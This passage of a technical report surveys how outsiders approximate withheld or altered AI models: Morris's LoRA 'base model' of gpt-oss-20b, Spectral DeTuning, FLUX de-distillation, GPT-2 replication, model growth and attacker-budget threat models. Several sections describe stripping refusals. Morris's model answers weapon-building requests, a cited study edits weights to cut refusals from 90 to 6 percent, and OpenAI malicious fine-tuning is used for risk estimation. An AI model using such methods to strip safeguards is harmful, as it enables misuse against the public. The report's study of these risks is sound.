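A restorer can also connect an image generator to a language model, so that one system can both converse and draw. An early example is GILL, from *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023). It keeps an open text-only language model frozen and trains a small network to convert the model's internal state into the input that a ready-made image generator expects. LLaVA's projector works in the opposite direction. GILL can also retrieve an existing picture instead of drawing one, and its developers published their code and trained models. With this approach, the restorer doesn't have to train an image generator, but the quality of the pictures depends largely on which generator is available.

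Tong and colleagues trained a new generator instead. They fed 256 learnable vectors along with the user's prompt into Qwen2.5, an open text model from Alibaba, and used the model's outputs for those vectors to guide a diffusion model. The diffusion model produces SigLIP2 patch vectors, which the separately trained decoder turns into a picture. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a 2.4-billion-parameter diffusion model, the system scored 0.495 on GenEval. An otherwise identical system that used FLUX's codes scored 0.396, about the same as Meta's withheld Chameleon. FLUX's encoder and decoder copy images more accurately, so copying accuracy is evidently not what matters most for a generator.

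The team used Google's chips and gives no training hours. The run covered 30,000 steps of 2,048 examples, which puts the compute at roughly

6 × 3.9 billion × 256 × 61 million ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or between $600 and $6,000. The decoder, trained on five times as many pictures as Zheng and colleagues used, would add between $120 and $1,200. Neither figure includes generating 24.7 million training pictures with a version of FLUX. Those pictures mattered a great deal: with web pictures alone, the system scored only 0.259. As LLaVA's developers did with GPT-4, the team relied on an existing model as a teacher, though this one was free to download.

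Tong and colleagues did not freeze the language model during this first stage, but they did freeze it in one version of a second stage, which used only 60,000 high-quality examples. After that stage, all the versions built on SigLIP2, including the one with the frozen language model, scored at least 0.794 on GenEval, while the best version built on FLUX's codes scored 0.782. Learning to draw did not noticeably harm the system's ability to understand pictures. It scored 41.1 on MMMU, against 40.2 for a version that had never learned to draw, although its score for reading text in pictures fell from 44.7 to 39.6.

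## gpt-oss-20b: approximating an unreleased base model

Adding vision to gpt-oss-20b gave it an ability that OpenAI had never trained into it. OpenAI must have already had a base model, however, before it trained the released version to act as an assistant. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published an attempt to rebuild that base model less than two weeks after OpenAI's release in August 2025. He called his version gpt-oss-20b-base, and critics soon disputed the name.

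### What post-training changes

OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, it then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which used a large amount of compute. The models learned to reason at length before answering, to use tools and to follow a chat format in which special tokens mark who is speaking. A base model lacks this training and only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with ten more questions, as on a quiz page.

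Researchers want base models partly for their more varied text and partly to find out which behaviours come from post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, compares six base models from four developers with their post-trained versions. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for gpt-oss.

Post-training seems to leave most of a model's knowledge in place. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes small models that were trained to give wrong answers on a counting task they had already learned. In most cases, the correct count could still be read from the models' internal states.

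The changes to the weights are small but widespread. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared published base models with their post-trained versions. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the amount of stretching along each one. He and Cao found that supervised post-training roughly produces

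W_post ≈ α (UQ) Σ (VQ)ᵀ

where α is a single scaling factor and Q is a rotation. The pretrained structure survives, slightly turned. But outsiders can't calculate Q for gpt-oss without the base model, and every layer has its own. Reinforcement learning has a different pattern. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it changed only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters in ten models, though these were scattered across nearly every matrix.

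### Morris's low-rank patch

Morris first tried and failed to get base-model text out of gpt-oss with clever prompts. According to VentureBeat (2025), he changed his approach after a conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines. If most of the pretrained knowledge is still in the weights, a small low-rank correction might restore the base model's behaviour.

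Morris therefore used LoRA, which adds a product BA to a frozen matrix W. At rank 16, B has 16 columns, b₁ to b₁₆, and A has 16 rows, a₁ to a₁₆. For an input x, the layer's new output is

W′x = Wx + b₁(a₁ · x) + … + b₁₆(a₁₆ · x)

The correction reduces its input to 16 numbers and can change the output along at most 16 independent directions, out of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b's internal state. It can switch a general tendency on or off, such as treating all text as a conversation, but it can store little new factual information.

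Rank also limits how well a patch can undo earlier training. If Δ is the difference between the base matrix and the released one, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its amounts of stretching in descending order, then the best possible rank-16 patch leaves an error of

‖Δ − BA‖² = σ₁₇² + σ₁₈² + …

If Δ stretched all 2,880 directions equally, the patch would remove only 0.6 percent of the squared difference. Real changes are less even, so a patch would probably remove more. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's changes are nearly full-rank, so almost none of these σ values are zero. A low-rank patch to a few layers almost certainly can't restore OpenAI's original weights.

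The model's information page, jxm's *gpt-oss-20b-base* (jxm is Morris's username), describes rank-16 corrections to the MLP layers at positions 7, 15 and 23. MLP layers process each token separately, and in gpt-oss each one contains 32 alternative networks called experts. The page gives 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3 percent of the model. That number doesn't fit the description. From the dimensions OpenAI published, each expert needs 14,400 trainable numbers per unit of rank, so the patch should have

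3 × 32 × 16 × 14,400 ≈ 22.1 million

The published count matches exactly if the rank was 32 and the patch also covered the attention matrices in all 24 layers. So Morris probably changed more of the model than he described, though still very little of it.

He trained the model on around 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, formatted as much like ordinary pretraining data as possible. He aimed to teach the model nothing new. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,270 at the late-2026 price of the slightly older H100. OpenAI's original run for gpt-oss-20b took somewhat more than 210,000 H100-hours, about 270 times as many GPU-hours.

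Most of those 768 hours were probably avoidable. The run had 1,500 steps of 16 samples, each at most 8,192 tokens long, so it processed no more than 197 million tokens. With 3.6 billion active parameters, this takes at most

4 × 3.6 billion × 197 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about an hour and a half on one H100 at the chip speed in the European Commission's example. Morris told VentureBeat that the available software for training mixture-of-experts models crashed often. He had to write his own program to save progress frequently and skip batches that might overload the memory. A restorer with better software might have paid a few dollars for the same training.

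### Recovery or imitation

The new model writes like a base model. In the examples on jxm's page, it continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with a list of other quiz questions, and it adds advertising codes to the start of a web address. It also complies with requests that gpt-oss refuses, including requests for instructions for building a weapon. This was foreseeable, and OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model for harmful uses before release to see how far an attacker could get. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining text, so even the true base model would lack much of that knowledge.

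Critics objected that Morris had extracted nothing and had only made a new fine-tune that imitates a base model. Post-training teaches a model how an assistant behaves, and it also teaches the model to assume that every prompt comes from someone talking to an assistant. The critics argued that Morris had removed only that assumption. Morris replied that he was claiming to have recovered the base model's "distribution" (the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens) "with some error", not its weights.

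The main disagreement is over the size of that error, which nobody outside OpenAI can measure. Morris's best evidence is how little he trained the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that LoRA fails to add genuinely different skills after pretraining because they require larger changes to the weights. If so, the model's fluent, varied text must draw mostly on what OpenAI had already taught it. Morris's tests with book excerpts support the same conclusion. The model reproduced three of six excerpts from copyrighted books word for word, and it is unlikely to have learned them from 20,000 random web pages.

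But recalling a book shows only that gpt-oss still stored the text. The released model might have recited the same passages with a suitable prompt, and six excerpts are too few for a comparison. Fine-tuning can also bring out memorised text without turning a model back into a base model. *Fine-tuning LLMs to expand on summaries unearths pretraining texts* describes models that were trained to turn plot summaries into full paragraphs and then reproduced passages from books outside the fine-tuning data.

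The critics' best evidence is that the model can still behave like an assistant. It sometimes replies like a polite chatbot when a prompt is laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, and it can still reason through problems in OpenAI's chat format, though less well. OpenAI's training data ran to June 2024, by which time the web was full of chatbot transcripts, so even an untouched base model would probably continue such a dialogue politely. The model's ability to use the chat format is stronger evidence, because OpenAI introduced that format in post-training and an untouched base model should not have learned it.

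There is a more basic problem with the training target. Let p be the probabilities of the true base model and q those of the rebuilt one. The usual measure of how far q is from p is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

summed over all possible next tokens and averaged over many positions in a text. Recovery would mean making this small. Morris couldn't do so directly because he didn't have p. He trained q to predict FineWeb, so with enough training and a large enough patch, he would have ended up with a model of FineWeb rather than of OpenAI's base model. Only the smallness of the patch held it near its starting point. Many developers suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic text. If that includes pretraining, the true base model may sound less natural than Morris's version, and natural-looking samples would then be poor evidence of recovery.

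A model family whose developer published both versions would allow a proper test. A researcher could apply Morris's method to the assistant version of Qwen3 8B, for instance, and compare the result with Alibaba's own base model. The recovery rate would be

R = 1 − D(base‖rebuilt) / D(base‖assistant)

which is 1 for a perfect recovery and 0 if the patch brought the model no closer. The researcher should measure R on computer code, mathematics and other languages as well as on web pages. A model that had merely learned to imitate FineWeb would score well on web pages and badly elsewhere. It would also help to give an unrelated model the same training and see whether it ends up just as close to Qwen's base model. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try his method on Qwen's models next.

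An experiment on a different kind of change shows why such a test should measure weights and behaviour separately. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five assistant models to stop them refusing harmful requests, which cut the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1 percent of which consisted of refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61 percent, yet on average the training reversed only 0.4 percent of the edit, having restored refusal through other changes to the weights. Morris may likewise have restored much of the old behaviour while leaving almost all of OpenAI's post-training in the weights.

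The difference between Morris's model and the real base matters little to someone who wants free-flowing text or a model that doesn't refuse, but it matters for work that needs the base weights themselves. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) presents a way to repair abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. The method subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, discards the weaker parts of the difference and adds the rest back to the base. Morris's model can't replace the base in this method, because subtracting it from gpt-oss-20b gives −BA, his own patch with the sign reversed, which contains no record of what OpenAI changed.

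### Spectral DeTuning

Under other conditions, outsiders can recover the original weights almost exactly. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, considered a developer who keeps a model private but publishes several versions of it, each fine-tuned with LoRA. The developer has merged the corrections into the weights, so users see only the sums

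W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the same in every version and each correction Mᵢ has a rank of at most r. The team's method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the W and Mᵢ that make

Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − W − Mᵢ‖²

as small as possible while respecting the limit on rank. It starts by averaging the published matrices to get a first guess at W. It subtracts this guess from each version and keeps only the r strongest directions of what remains, which gives an estimate of each correction. Removing those corrections and averaging again gives a better W, and the computer repeats the two steps until the answer settles. It never has to run the models and needs no training data.

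Two versions are not enough to determine W. Subtracting one from the other cancels W, but the remainder, M₁ − M₂, can be split into two low-rank matrices in many ways, and each split implies a different W. Further versions rule out the wrong splits. In the experiments, five fine-tunes were enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The language model Mistral-7B needed 12 after supervised fine-tuning and eight after a further stage of training on preferred and rejected answers.

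Horwitz and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion from fine-tunes that hobbyists had posted online. A typical weight in the fine-tunes differed from the original by about 0.0003. In the recovered model, the difference was about a billionth. The recovered model's pictures were almost identical to the original's, scoring 0.009 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tunes. Recovering Mistral-7B took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, so the compute costs almost nothing.

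The attacker can work out the ranks from the differences between versions, and can spot a version that comes from another model because its difference from the rest has full rank. But the method works only if there are several corrections and they are low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had released a family of models this way, and they tested the method on originals that were already public. They did not solve the harder case of models whose developers had fine-tuned every weight.

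Spectral DeTuning is unlikely to recover the base model of gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning probably made changes of high rank. Hobbyists have made many LoRA fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b, but these all start from the released model, so applying the method to them would only recover the weights OpenAI already published.

### Undoing distillation in FLUX.1

Image-model users face a similar problem with FLUX.1 [dev], an open 12-billion-parameter generator from Black Forest Labs. The company trained it by guidance distillation and did not release the undistilled original. An ordinary diffusion model makes two predictions at each step, v₁ with the user's caption and v₀ without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the caption more closely:

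T(w) = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

The guidance scale w sets the amount of exaggeration. Distillation trains a model to take w as an extra input and produce T(w) in one pass. This roughly halves the computation per picture, but the user no longer has the two separate predictions.

If the distillation was accurate, the released model still determines both v₁ and v₀. Its output at w = 1 gives v₁ = T(1), and combining that with its output at w = 2 gives v₀ = 2T(1) − T(2). The restorer therefore has an exact target to train against, which Morris did not have. The developer nyanko7 used this relationship in *Flux-dev-de-distill*, training a copy of FLUX.1 [dev] until its two predictions, combined by the usual formula, matched the released model's output at guidance scales from 1 to 4.

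Training used 150,000 photographs and took about 12 hours for 6,000 steps of 32 samples each. nyanko7 doesn't give the number of GPUs, but one eight-GPU machine would use 96 GPU-hours in that time, which would cost about $280 at the H100 price. InstantX, which repackaged the model, noticed some loss of quality compared with FLUX.1 [dev]. PromptLayer's *LibreFLUX* describes a larger project by jimmycarter, who started from the faster FLUX.1 [schnell] and used half a million images and about 1,500 H100-hours, which would cost around $4,400.

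Nobody outside the company has the undistilled FLUX.1, so outsiders cannot measure how close either version came to it. In *Z-Image-De-Turbo*, Burkett undid the distillation of the fast version of Z-Image, a newer image generator from Alibaba, by fine-tuning it on pictures it had generated. Alibaba has also released the undistilled model, which ComfyUI describes as slower but richer in visual detail, so anyone can compare Burkett's approximation with the original.

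## GPT-2 and after: approximating a withheld flagship from smaller models

Morris started from a model that was the same size as the base model he wanted and already had most of its knowledge. When a developer publishes its small models but withholds the largest, outsiders have to supply both the extra capacity and the extra training. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, withholding the largest version for nine months.

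### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI wanted time to study each size before publishing the next. Meanwhile, it let four universities and institutes study the unreleased models under legal agreements.

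By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a model of the largest size. In those months, a model of that size stayed off the internet mostly because people who could have published one chose not to. Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and the startup AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a replica, then changed his mind after talking with researchers.

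The withheld model's text was also not much more credible to readers than text from the released models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model released in May, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model released in August, and 6.91 for the largest model. The August release therefore closed 77 percent of the gap in ratings between the May model and the largest. OpenAI cited the small remaining gain as a reason to release the largest model, along with the lack of strong evidence of misuse.

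### The Brown University replication

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model after the August release and before November. They and their colleagues describe it in *OpenGPT-2*.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText, a private collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The students rebuilt WebText from a public archive of Reddit posts. They collected the linked pages, extracted the text and kept only what was in English. They dropped Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it, and removed near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. They adapted their training code from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings.

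Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, but the students didn't pay it because Google provided the chips. They noted that slower hardware would have been much cheaper. The $50,000 price has since fallen a great deal.

To compare their model with OpenAI's, they used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ) )

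A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better, and the students reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most test sets. That suggests a recovery rate near 100 percent in predicting text, though Cornell's volunteers did not rate the replica. The students' data differed from the original. A sample of WebText that OpenAI released later included documents as short as 40 tokens, which the students had filtered out. The students tried several times to get details of the model and its evaluation from OpenAI, without success.

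Self-reported scores from a first attempt warrant some caution. In *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that he had let training and test data mix when evaluating his replica, which makes a model look better than it is.

The Brown students trained all 1.5 billion weights from scratch. The only part of OpenAI's download they reused was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This saved no noticeable compute, but it made the perplexities comparable, because perplexity depends on how the text is divided. The $50,000 is therefore the price of retraining from a published recipe rather than restoring a model from released parts. It would have been about the same if OpenAI had released the paper and the tokenizer but no model.

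The students gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that delaying a release protects the public only if the model is hard to replicate, and they had shown that GPT-2 wasn't. They also argued that large language models are the best tool for detecting text from other language models, so defenders needed one.

The first argument does not account for people who might misuse GPT-2 but could not train it themselves. Two students with free chips and two co-authors who had more experience could replicate the model, but Solaiman and colleagues had watched online forums where people discussed misusing it and found that these people understood little about machine learning. After the students published their model, those people needed only to download it. However, more than five groups already had the means to replicate GPT-2, so someone would probably have published a model soon. Solaiman and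 colleagues reached the same view, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions.

The second argument is weaker. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a different and much smaller model, on GPT-2's output. The detector recognised about 95 percent of the text from the largest version. OpenAI had published sample output from all four sizes in May, so outsiders could have trained such a detector without the flagship's weights.

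### Growing a larger network from a smaller one

The students could not simply have loaded the weights of GPT-2's smaller versions, because every matrix in the flagship is larger. Researchers have since developed several ways to expand a small model into a larger one, which then needs less training than one trained from scratch.

Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, describe the simplest to follow, HyperCloning, which they developed at Apple. It doubles the width of a network by keeping two copies of its internal state. If a layer in the small model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the large model's layer starts as

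W′ = ½ [ W  W ; W  W ]

where the semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower. Given two stacked copies of x, each half of the output is ½Wx + ½Wx = Wx. The output head averages the two copies in the same way. Before any training, the large model therefore gives exactly the same predictions as the small one, and the conversion itself takes almost no compute.

At this point the new model has up to four times as many weights but no new ability. Its matrices have at most half the rank they could have, so much of the added capacity is unused. Ordinary training has to make the copies diverge. Samragh and colleagues found that the similarity between most copies fell during training, and that the finished matrices used about as many independent directions as those of a model trained from scratch.

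The team tested HyperCloning on three families of open models, for example growing OLMo from 1 to 2.9 billion parameters. Models trained from scratch took 2.2 to 4 times as long to reach their final accuracy, averaged over ten tests, as the grown models took to match it. Early in training, the grown models lost some of their inherited ability before regaining it, which the team could not explain. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) later used HyperCloning to enlarge a 180-million-parameter model to 572 million before adapting it to new languages.

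Wang, Panda and colleagues had earlier let the computer learn how to stretch the weights, as *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (2023) describes. Their method, LiGO, builds each layer i of the large model from all the layers j of the small one:

W′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Bⱼ Wⱼ Aⱼᵀ

The matrices Aⱼ and Bⱼ widen each layer, and the numbers wᵢⱼ set how much of each old layer goes into each new one. Training fits these for just 100 steps, then discards them and continues with the large model as usual. Copying and stacking layers are special cases of this formula.

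Growing BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, out of a smaller version saved 44.7 percent of the compute needed to train it from scratch, with about the same scores on later tasks. Growing the second-smallest GPT-2 design from the smallest saved 22.5 percent. In the same experiments, stacking copies of BERT's layers, a simpler method that other researchers published in 2019, saved 34.1 percent. Using the small model as a teacher instead of a starting point took 5.7 percent more compute than training from scratch.

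Applying these results to the Brown students' bill gives a rough idea of what growth is worth. If a method saves a share s of the compute, the run costs (1 − s) × $50,000:

| Measured case | Compute saved | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| LiGO, smallest GPT-2 design to the next | 22.5% | $38,750 |
| Stacking copied layers, BERT | 34.1% | $32,950 |
| LiGO, BERT | 44.7% | $27,650 |
| HyperCloning, smallest speed-up | 55% | $22,700 |
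| HyperCloning, largest speed-up | 75% | $12,500 |

None of these experiments tested the methods on the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the true figure could lie outside the table's range. Wang and colleagues found that starting from a larger model saves more compute. BERT-Large took 45.2 percent less compute when they grew it from BERT-Base, and 30.3 percent less when they grew it from the smaller BERT-Small. Publishing the second-largest model therefore probably reduces the compute needed to approximate the largest one more than publishing only the smallest does. In either case, the restorer still has to do all the work of collecting the training data and getting the code working.

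### Adding layers and experts

A model can also be enlarged by adding layers. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They copied it, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and stacked the two. The resulting model had 48 layers and 10.7 billion parameters.

Joining the models this way damages them at first, because layer 24 now feeds into a copy of layer 9 instead of layer 25. The team removed layers around the join to make this jump smaller. Stacking two complete copies would have sent the output of layer 32 back into layer 1. After the surgery, they continued pretraining, and the model recovered quickly. Its average on six standard tests reached 66.0, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Each billion tokens of such training takes

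6 × 10.7 billion × 1 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or about $110 at the chip speed in the European Commission's example and $1,100 at a tenth of that speed.

The comparison with Mistral 7B doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new layers, because SOLAR also had more training. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes a control in which the original model gets the extra training without the extra layers. It also tests LLaMA PRO, which inserts copied layers at intervals, sets them to have no effect at first, and trains only the new layers. Enlarging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 11.5 billion this way takes roughly a quarter less compute per token than training every layer, because most of the weights stay frozen.

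SOLAR's developers took inspiration from sparse upcycling, a 2022 method by Komatsuzaki and colleagues that turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. The method copies each MLP layer several times to make the experts and adds a small new network, the router, to choose which of them process each token. The experts start identical, and further training makes them specialise. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has 5 billion of its weights in MLP layers. With eight copies of each layer, it would have 2 + 8 × 5 = 42 billion parameters, six times as many. If the router picks two experts per token, 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 billion would be active, so each token would take 1.7 times as much training compute as in the original model.

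Kim and colleagues report that Komatsuzaki and colleagues also saw performance recover rapidly after converting a model to a mixture of experts. Kim and colleagues chose to add layers instead because mixtures of experts need special software to train and run efficiently. Morris's training runs for gpt-oss-20b crashed repeatedly, which suggests that this was a practical concern.

### Steering with small models and longer answers

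Proxy tuning leaves the large model's weights alone and changes its output as it writes. The restorer fine-tunes a small model, then runs three models side by side: the large one, the tuned small one and the same small one before tuning. For each possible next token t, the software adds up their scores:

z_t = z_t(large) + z_t(small, tuned) − z_t(small, untuned)

The difference between the last two terms is how much tuning changed the small model's scores. If tuning raised a token's score by 2, its odds in the combined system rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 relative to a token whose score did not change. The knowledge still comes mainly from the large model. With a 70-billion-parameter model and two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, tuning takes about a tenth of the compute per token that tuning the large model would, and generating text takes 20 percent more compute than using the large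 model alone.

This method can't replace a missing flagship, because it needs a large model to steer and access to that model's scores. It is useful when a developer publishes a large base model but withholds the tuned version. The models must also share a vocabulary. If Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer has the same vocabulary as the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, for example, a small team could tune Glimmer and use it to steer Spark Open without training the larger model.

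A restorer with only a small model can instead spend more compute on each answer. The model can reason at greater length, or it can try a problem several times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and something can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time would have an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. This costs ten times as much per answer but adds no training cost. If the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, it would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, and if it lacks a necessary fact, it may never succeed. Repeated sampling also requires a reliable way to check answers, which is often available for computer code but usually not for legal advice.

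Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares a smaller model, Muse Spark 1.3, with a flagship, Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the two Wonder models. Meta ran both at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted their scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in post-training against their scores on untargeted tasks. More reasoning improved both models on untargeted tasks by similar amounts, but at the same score on targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones. If that holds generally, a restorer who let the smaller model reason longer until it matched the flagship on popular benchmarks would still have a less versatile model.

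Meta attributes the difference to Wonder's larger, stronger base models. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers just two models, both Meta's, and they may differ in other ways.

### What the small model doesn't know

SOLAR offers a way to check which abilities growth restores. Mistral has a larger open model, Mixtral 8x7B, that can stand in for a withheld flagship. These are the scores of the three pretrained models, before any instruction tuning:

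| Test | Mistral 7B | SOLAR 10.7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.8 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 90% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 64.2 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 17% |
| Average of all six tests | 61.0 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 68% |

SOLAR, the grown model, nearly caught up with Mixtral in mathematics but gained little on MMLU, the test that depends most on knowledge. Mathematical skill of this kind can improve with a modest amount of well-chosen training data, whereas knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects has to come from broad training data. Instruction tuning raised SOLAR's average to 74.2, above the 72.6 of Mixtral's tuned version, but the averages hide the five points by which SOLAR still trailed on MMLU.

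The OLMo experiment shows where the savings from growth come from. The 1-billion-parameter model had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens before Samragh and colleagues downloaded it, and they trained the enlarged one on about 250 billion more:

compute inherited: 6 × 1 billion × 2.4 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

compute added: 6 × 2.9 billion × 250 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The original developer had already supplied about three quarters of the total compute. The team measured its speed-up against a model trained from scratch with only the remaining quarter. A developer's real flagship would have had far more. Training a 2.9-billion-parameter OLMo on the full 2.4 trillion tokens would have taken 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, nearly ten times what the team used. The team didn't train such a model, so we don't know how close the grown one came to it.

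Starting from a trained smaller model also helps less the longer training lasts. Samragh and colleagues grew the same 1.3-billion-parameter model from small models trained on 16, 32 or 64 billion tokens. The best-trained starting point gave the best results, especially early on, but the differences shrank as training continued. A 75 percent saving in a short run would therefore probably be a smaller percentage of a flagship's full training. Even if the full saving held, the remaining quarter of a flagship's cost would be a great deal of money.

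### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta's October 2026 releases are a current example. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as paid services. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not yet said whether it would publish the weights. Three days later Meta released the weights of the less capable Muse Spark Open and kept Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang gave the reasons for the policy as "both safety and capabilities", according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026).

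The word "capabilities" in Wang's second reason could mean either that Wonder is too capable to release safely or that Meta wants to keep its technical lead. Five weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Meta's decision to sell access to Wonder fits either reading, because it lets the company both monitor customers and charge them.

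Wonder is considerably stronger than Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranked Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He placed Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The open model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta had already improved on that version with Spark 1.3 before it launched Wonder.

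Lambert estimated that Meta's extra safety training lowered the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, by only about one point, though some observers suspected that the training had damaged the model. If Lambert is right, restorers would gain little by reversing the training.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured what it would cost to close the gap. Meta's announcement does not give Wonder's size or the amount of data behind it. An illustration has to rest on guesses. Suppose a restorer doubled Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active parameters and trained the result on 10 trillion tokens, as many as Chameleon had:

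6 × 84 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This would cost about $8.4 million at the European Commission's chip speed and $84 million at a tenth of that speed. If growth saved 75 percent, the cost would fall to between $2.1 million and $21 million. These figures exclude reinforcement learning, failed runs and salaries, and the result might not match Wonder. The tools are less of an obstacle, because PyTorch supports supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the open model.

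The licence could complicate such a project. It allows internal research, but a company that uses the model in products and earns more than $20 million a month in total needs a separate agreement with Meta. According to Lambert, the terms also cover derivatives and the model's output, so it is legally unclear whether others may train on text the model generates. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

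A restorer with millions of dollars would have little reason to start from Muse Spark Open, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are stronger. Similarly, by the time OpenAI released its flagship GPT-2 model in November 2019, other developers had already published larger language models.

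## gpt-oss, Inkling and Muse Spark Open: the attacker each developer assumed

A developer can't know who will download its weights or how much they will spend on changing them. Before a release, it has to choose an attacker budget, which is the money, compute, data, skill and time it expects a hostile user to have. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta have each published something about this choice for a recent open model, but only OpenAI named a sum of money.

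### OpenAI's seven-figure attacker

Developers of earlier open models usually estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker would retrain the released version first. At OpenAI, they trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how capable it had become. They kept these versions private.

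Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and has a compute budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours". At the late-2026 H100 price of $2.95 per hour, $1 million buys about 339,000 GPU-hours and $10 million about 3.4 million. They assumed that this attacker could do a lot of further training but lacked the expertise and compute to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

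The assumption about compute fits only the lower part of that range. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6.2 million at the same price. An attacker with $1 million could pay for 16 percent of that run, and one with nearly $10 million could pay for all of it. Near the top of the range, only a lack of skill and data would stop the attacker from training a similar model.

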